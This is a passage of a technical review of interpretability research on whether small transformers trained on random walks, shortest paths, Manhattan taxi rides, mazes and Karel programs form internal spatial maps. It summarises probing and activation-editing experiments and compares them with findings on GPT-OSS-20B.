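A model that has worked out its position no longer needs the moves that led there. Baumgartner and colleagues tested for this with walks that close a loop, such as

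aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST

where the next name must be aa. At the input to a chosen layer, they set the activations at every direction except the last to zero and left the names alone. On loops of four to 12 steps, the random-walk model almost always failed when they did this in the early layers. When they did it at layer 8 or later, it always succeeded. By then, the model had moved the information it needed from the direction tokens to other tokens.

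The coordinate probe peaks at the same layer, which suggests that the model uses the coordinates to close the loop, but the researchers did not test this by editing the coordinates. In their other intervention, they changed a single step by copying the output of layer 1's attention at a direction token from one walk into another. In 97.4% of 1,000 trials, the model then named the cell that lay in the copied direction from its own position. This shows where the model updates its position, but not how later layers use the result.

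In the path model and the hybrid, accuracy recovered gradually as the researchers moved the same intervention to later layers. They conclude that these models rely on the listed directions throughout. The curves aren't strictly comparable, though, because these two models had to find a whole path rather than a single name.

### Why the path model formed no such map

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that training on random walks encourages a model to learn a general map, while training on shortest paths encourages it to learn shortcuts that work only on problems like those in training. Their behavioural tests support this. The random-walk model predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on 5×5 grids, which it had never seen. The path model was perfect on its own task, but it solved only 3.6% of problems that required crossing a 5×5 grid from edge to edge, and none when the walk had a different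 length from those in training. The hybrid solved 42.2% of problems on 5×5 grids.

A simple count, not in their paper, shows why the two tasks make different demands. A walk on 16 cells can enter a new cell at most 15 times, so at least 105 of the 120 steps lead to a cell the text has already named. To predict that name, the model has to identify which earlier cell the step returns to, often after a long detour.

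The path model can find the directions of a shortest path just by adding up the moves listed in the walk from the start to the goal, although it also has to name the cells along the way. For example, if the walk goes EAST, SOUTH, EAST, two steps east and one south make a shortest path in any order, because there are no walls. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise suggest that the path-trained models keep adding up moves instead of using a stored map.

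The random-walk model and the path model differ in the walks they read, the task they perform and the tokens used to compute their loss, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most. Training a model to predict both the random walk and the shortest path that follows it would help separate these causes.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) compares models that other researchers trained on simulated taxi rides. The text of each ride gives its origin, its destination and a list of compass moves. All rides use the same map of Manhattan, so these models can store the map in their weights, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues' models have to build a new one for each walk.

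Beckmann and colleagues decoded a model's position by averaging its activations at each intersection and matching new activations to the closest average. The table compares two models of the same size, one trained on random walks and the other on shortest paths with some noise added.

| Measure | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 17.1% | 99.6% |
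| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection correctly decoded by a linear probe | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Angular error when steering the model in a chosen direction | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The path-trained model had processed more text, so a shorter training run doesn't explain its weaker map. It does almost as well in the last row, which tests its internal representation of the goal's direction. This fits the idea that training on shortest paths mainly teaches a model which way to go.

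The first row probably exaggerates what path-trained models lack, because matching to averages can miss position information that a trained linear probe finds. In a smaller model trained on exact shortest paths, matching to averages identified the position 53.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the probe.

For the random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues also carried out the kind of edit that is still missing for GPT-OSS-20B's decoded map. They chose two intersections, X and T, from which different moves lead to the same goal. When the taxi reached X, they changed the activation at layer 11:

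h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

Here u_X is the average activation at X minus the average over all intersections, and u_T is defined the same way for T. After the edit, the model made the move that was right from T in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used random intersections instead.

Even with an accurate map, the random-walk model made an illegal move in 8.5% of rides much longer than those in training. The researchers who trained it had concluded from such errors that its map of Manhattan was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues found that the map was accurate but that the activations for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger, and the model may then choose a move that is legal only at the wrong intersection.

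Such slips accounted for about a quarter of the illegal moves. In those cases, removing the wrong intersection's signal cut the probability of an illegal move by 55%. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%. Arghal and colleagues' recovery rate shows only that an error fits the decoded map. The drop in errors after correcting the model's position is much better evidence that the wrong position caused them.

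### Reading a maze from one token

Earlier work on mazes shows that training on paths can also produce a map. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) describes each maze as a list of connections between neighbouring cells, in random order. After the list, the sequence gives the start, the target, a token that marks the beginning of the path, and the path itself. Every cell has its own token, such as (1,3).

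Their best model has about 9.6 million parameters. Like Baumgartner and colleagues' path model, it learned only from its errors on the path. Even so, linear probes could read the walls from the single token that marks the beginning of the path. The researchers trained a separate probe for each side of each cell, which avoids the restriction on Arghal and colleagues' linear probe. The probes worked best at layer 2, where they were right more than 90% of the time. By comparison, a rule that predicted only the outer walls would be right about 65% of the time on a 6×6 maze without loops. (This baseline is not in the paper.)

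A second, smaller model trained on mazes without forks developed no clear linear map, even though its training loss covered the whole text. In these mazes, the model only has to follow a corridor after choosing its first step. Whether a model develops a map may therefore depend on whether it needs the layout to do its task. Adding up moves is enough on an open grid, but in a maze with forks the model has to find out which branch leads to the target.

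Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the walls their probes found. Their best model reached the target in 99.2% of 6×6 mazes without loops, but only 84.0% of its paths stayed within the walls, so in at least 15% of the mazes it must have reached the target by crossing a wall. The map and the model's performance improved at the same points in training, which the researchers call suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map has a causal role.

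### Editing a maze

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, by Alex Spies and colleagues, reports that causal test on two similar models with about 19 million parameters each. The researchers found the relevant features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break an activation down into many features, most of them zero at any one time, and then rebuild the activation from them. Because so few features are active at once, a single feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a connection between two cells.

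In these models' prompts, a semicolon follows each connection. Attention in the first layer copies the names of the two connected cells to the semicolon, so Spies and colleagues looked for features there. In one model, nicknamed Terry, they found a single feature for each connection. In the other, Stan, each connection also involved a general feature shared by all of them. The researchers think this explains why earlier edits with linear probes failed, since moving an activation along a probe's direction would also disturb the general feature.

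They then turned individual connection features on or off after the first layer and checked whether the model's path changed to suit the altered maze. In one example, turning on the feature for a connection between (1,2) and (1,3) made Terry route through the new opening. Adding connections worked better than removing them. For Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but Stan couldn't solve the mazes in the removal tests even before the edit, because they had more connections than it could handle in its prompt. The comparison between adding and removing therefore depends on Terry's results.

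The difference may have a simple explanation that is not in the paper. When the researchers turn off a connection at the semicolon, the names of its two cells are still in the text, and later layers can read them again. Nothing in the text contradicts an added connection, because the text lists connections but not walls.

### States that the text never contains

The maze models receive the whole layout in their prompts. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a model represents states that never appear in its text. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles, and limited the programs to five commands: move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker.

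Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 examples. Each example contains five pairs of 8×8 grids, showing the world before and after a program runs, followed by the program. The examples omit the grids in between. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

As the model wrote each program, probes predicted the robot's state after every command: the direction it faced, its position relative to its start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A good score could still mislead. The activations might contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and a powerful probe might learn to run the program itself. Jin and Rinard designed a control for this:

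1. Let the model write a program, and store its activations at each command.
2. Run the program normally, record the robot's state after each command, and train a probe to predict these states from the activations.
3. Give the commands new meanings, for example by swapping turnLeft and turnRight. Run the same program from the same starting grids and record the new states.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind to predict the new states from the original activations.
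5. Compare the two scores. If the activations contain only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. If they contain the robot's normal state, the new probe has to convert it and should do worse.

They tried a "flip", which swaps the two turns, and an "adversarial" version that changes every command. Suppose the robot starts facing north and runs a program of three commands:

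| Command | Normal meaning | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | Moves one cell north | Moves one cell north | Turns to face west |
| turnRight | Turns to face east | Turns to face west | Moves one cell west |
| move | Moves one cell east | Moves one cell west | Turns to face south |

The next table gives the probes' scores for the current state, each an average over the three properties.

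| Probe | Normal | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a record of the commands. The larger drop for the adversarial version is hard to interpret because four of the five commands turn the robot, instead of the usual two. This makes the robot's direction harder to work out from a list of commands, so a probe that ran the program itself might also do worse.

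The flip is a fairer comparison because it keeps the number of turns the same, but the drop is only 1.7 points for the largest probe. The drop might also come from the prompt, which shows where the robot ends up under the normal meanings. If the activations retained this information, it would help the normal probe more than the flipped one. When Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones, the gap for the probe with one hidden layer shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1, though the empty grids were unlike anything in the model's training. They point out that the flip is a demanding control, since a probe can often compute the flipped state by mirroring the normal one.

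Another check rules out simple recall. All the training programs had at least six commands, so the model had never seen the result of a shorter one. The probes could still track the robot through the first five commands.

The drop after the flip is smaller for more powerful probes, falling from 5.9 points for the linear probe to 1.7 for the largest. A large MLP probe can apparently do much of the interpretation itself, which is a reason to be cautious about the maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded with such a probe.

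### Comparison with pretrained models

Researchers have found linearly readable maps of coordinates, walls and intersections in small models. We don't yet know whether GPT-OSS-20B has such a map, because Arghal and colleagues' linear probe could not have drawn it even if the model stored one linearly. In Jin and Rinard's experiments, MLP probes scored far higher than linear ones, which shows that small models don't always store such information linearly.

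Editing the map at a single layer has been enough to change the behaviour of small models, but patching one layer of GPT-OSS-20B never changed its move. Model size may not be the main reason for this difference. Spies and colleagues edited activations right after the first layer, before most of the network had used them, whereas the earliest patch on GPT-OSS-20B was at layer 7. The small models also choose a move immediately, while GPT-OSS-20B reasons first and can reread the board as it does so. Tehenan and colleagues and Qin and colleagues found that other pretrained models do respond to edits of spatial or relational information, though on tasks without grids.

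Training had a similar effect on Xia and colleagues' Qwen model, the only pretrained model for which there is a comparison. Its map of places was much more accurate after training on distances and bearings than after training on routes alone. GPT-OSS-20B's training doesn't much resemble random walks or shortest paths, so these results don't predict what kind of map it should have.

Architecture also affects how well these models generalize. In *MapFormer* (2025), only models whose encoding of position depends on the input stayed accurate on navigation sequences much longer than those in training. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) reports that a transformer with a two-dimensional memory perfectly predicted some kinds of held-out maze sequences. GPT-OSS-20B does not have a two-dimensional memory.

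These results may not apply to a general model, mainly because the small models had to learn some representation of space to reduce their training errors. A general model given the complete board in its prompt may not need one, since it can reread the board. It also has to recognise the board from ordinary symbols, whereas the maze models have a dedicated token for every cell and were trained on thousands or millions of examples in the same format.

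To test how much of the difference comes from training, researchers could train one copy of an open pretrained model on random walks and another on shortest paths, using boards with walls. They could then show both copies complete boards like those of Arghal and colleagues, compare the decoded maps with those from the original model, and check whether editing the maps changes the move.
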